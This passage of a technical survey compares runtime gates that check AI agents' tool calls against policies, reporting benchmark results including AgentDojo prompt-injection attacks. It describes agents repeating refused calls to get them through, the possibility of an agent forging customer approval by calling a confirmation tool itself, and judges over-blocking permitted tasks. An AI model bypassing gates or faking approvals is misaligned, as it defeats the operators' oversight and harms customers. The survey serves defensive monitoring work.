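This method is fast and predictable, but it works poorly for rules about many orders. If a context key holds only the latest approved order, approving order 18 overwrites order 17, and the gate then blocks a legitimate refund on order 17. The company could run a separate checker for each order, which is slicing again. R2 is also awkward to express, because ContrAgent's call counter covers the whole session instead of the last 24 hours.

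For duties such as R4, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of a session, but a service that runs for months may not have a natural end. ContrAgent can also block every other call until the agent makes the required one. Even then, the deletion may not happen, because the agent can stop instead.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer service procedures, with 280 tasks and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

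| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%. On older recordings of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, ContrAgent detected 75%. Perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded would have raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses came from missing rules.

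ContrAgent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's recorded attacks against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% and stopped only one harmless task that the agent would otherwise have completed. The generic approval rules in the earlier replay study had a much worse false alarm rate of 29.3%, but ContrAgent's rules had the advantage of taking the legitimate recipients partly from each task's reference solution, which a working service doesn't have. A version with rules learned from the attacks reduced the success rate to 0.8%, but the researchers tested it on the same attacks.

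The tests also show why a company should replay a rule on old logs before using it to block actions. In another customer service benchmark, the policies forbid an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs that ended in the correct result, so a gate enforcing it would have interrupted almost all of them.

### First-order rules expanded over the log

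*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) keeps variables in its rules. Before each call, its program adds the proposed call to the log and checks the rules that a finite log can violate. If a rule begins with "for all orders", the program lists the orders in the log, substitutes each one into the formula and evaluates each resulting formula separately. If the agent proposes refund(18) after approve(17), the program checks the formula for orders 17 and 18, and the check for order 18 fails. Every variable ranges over a finite list, so people writing rules don't need the safe-range test.

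First-order rules can handle any number of orders with one formula, which is the main argument for using them. They can also express requirements such as "every file or function named in the answer must appear in something the agent has read". Elkoussy and Perez applied that rule to 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about software. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those correct answers satisfied the rule.

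The simple evaluation method is slow on long logs. If a log has n events and m orders, checking R1 for every order takes about m × n steps. A day of the example service has 5 million events and 50,000 newly approved orders, so a single check takes 250 billion steps, or about 42 minutes at 10 nanoseconds per step. A better program would check only the order in the proposed call and keep a table of approvals, as history encoding does.

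The benchmark has twelve kinds of artificial task with arithmetic tools, and each task's rules come from a reference solution. In block-and-warn mode, the gate blocks a call and returns the reason. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies.

| Model | Compliance, without and with the gate | Correct answers, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 → 0.72 | 33% → 30% |
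| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 51% → 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 → 0.83 | 43% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 → 0.87 | 56% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 → 0.90 | 99% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 → 0.82 | 94% → 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 83% → 77% |

Compliance rose for five of the seven models, but accuracy fell for five. The average gain in accuracy, about 2 percentage points, comes entirely from two models. Without the gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved most tasks while passing only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls, so the gate probably interrupted many runs that would have reached the right answer.

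Block-and-warn also doesn't meet Ferrando's conditions, because it allows a refused call if the agent immediately repeats it with the same arguments. Agents did this after about 2% of refusals. A stricter mode, which ends the run after repeated violations, produced the lowest compliance of the three settings for three models, because a run that ends early leaves out required calls.

The compliance score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen3 model on a combination of compliance, correct answers and similarity to the reference run. On the full benchmark, its accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. Such training could reduce how many actions a gate has to block, although the experiment covered only one model.

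### Asking a solver at every call

Kamath and colleagues' tool, Agent-C, uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Suppose the log contains approve(17) and the model proposes refund(18):

1. Agent-C looks up any current data that the rule needs, such as who owns the order.
2. It combines the log, the proposed call and the rules in one formula.
3. It asks the solver whether some finite continuation satisfies all of them.
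4. No continuation can add an earlier approval, so the solver finds none.
5. Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another.

The solver can detect conflicts that separate checkers miss, such as a conflict between a duty to delete data eventually and a legal hold. If the agent itself accepts deletion requests and proposes to accept request 7 after a hold is placed on the same data, ContrAgent would allow this because it checks each rule independently. A solver that checks both rules together would block the action because no continuation satisfies both.

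Early verdicts depend on whether a compliant continuation exists. Agent-C's rules may add and multiply whole numbers, which is enough to make this question undecidable, meaning that no program can always answer it. The solver has two minutes, and Agent-C discards the call unless the solver confirms that a compliant continuation exists. If the solver can't decide, Agent-C therefore blocks a call that may have been harmless.

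The formula grows by one part for every event in the log. The solver can reuse earlier work, but the next call still has no guaranteed time limit. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with this checker, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without any safeguard. These times include the time the model spends generating text after a refusal, so they don't measure the solver's time alone.

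With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policies from 77.4% to 100%. The first figure is an average over 199 tasks of very different kinds:

| Tasks | Number | Followed the policies without Agent-C | Completed within the policies, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 115 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Airline, ordinary | 50 | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
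| Shop, forbidden goal | 17 | 23.5% | |
| Airline, forbidden goal | 17 | 47.1% | |

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its written rules. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks, which is a more informative result. But on the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed fewer with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%).

The written rules also have to match the policy, and the log has to be trustworthy. Since tau-bench had no event for a customer's permission, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`. The agent calls this tool itself, so it could create a false approval by calling it without asking the customer. The company should let only the managers' approval system log refund approvals.

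### Language models as judges

A language model can read the whole log and decide whether a proposed action breaks a rule written in plain English. Its strength is judging what a text means. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, and some caused harm through the agent's written answer. A language model that reads the answer might stop these attacks, which a gate that checks only tool calls can't do.

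Judges are less reliable when they have to keep track of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, generated artificial logs and asked models whether event A occurred and event B followed later. They varied the gap between the two events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to make more mistakes at a gap of about 10 steps and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this simple rule well, but their accuracy fell with distance on more complex rules. Adding more rules or more facts per step had a similar effect. The models had no tools for checking the logs, and newer models may do better.

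The researchers propose having a language model label the events and a formula-based monitor keep track of them. In their tests, this approach with small labelling models outperformed the largest models acting as judges. The comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because the same monitor with perfect labels supplied the correct answers. Still, giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably help them, so the order of events caused much of their difficulty.

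Alamdari and colleagues also tried to intervene before a violation. Their program generated possible continuations of up to three steps and used them to estimate the risk of a violation. If the risk was high, it chose among five new answers, reminded the agent of the rule, or replaced the action with one from a model instructed only to follow the rules. For every model and test environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations, but a company would have to find out which one works for its own agent. None of them can guarantee prevention, because the program predicts violations from only a sample of possible continuations.

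A judge can also block actions that the rules permit. On SOPBench, the second language model blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent but let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted ones. In Kamath and colleagues' shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, the judge DynaGuard reduced the share of tasks completed within the policies from 25.5% to 9.6%.

### From short tests to months of work

AgentLTL's reference runs contain 2 to 50 calls. In the example service, one user generates 50 events a day. Kamath and colleagues' ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took minutes. The longest distance in Alamdari and colleagues' artificial logs is 1,000 steps, which is equivalent to 20 days of activity for one user or 17 seconds for the whole service. These experiments start a new log for each task, so they provide little evidence about rules that compare users, such as R3, or approvals that must last for months.

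The differences between the methods grow with the log. The following estimates are for a single check of R1, if each tool works as described and a judge needs 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to read an event:

| Method | One year of one user's log | One day of the whole service's log |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, with a checker for each order | One lookup and one update | One lookup and one update |
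| AgentLTL | 3.3 million steps | 250 billion steps |
| Agent-C | A formula with 18,250 events | A formula with 5 million events |
| Language model that reads the whole log | 365,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |

Splitting the log into one part per order would make all four methods practical for R1, because a single order has only a few events. For R3, the log must be split by item, and the gate must have an up-to-date record of every earlier reading before the agent sends anything. If that record arrives 30 seconds late, the gate can either hold each message for 30 seconds or risk letting a forbidden one through.
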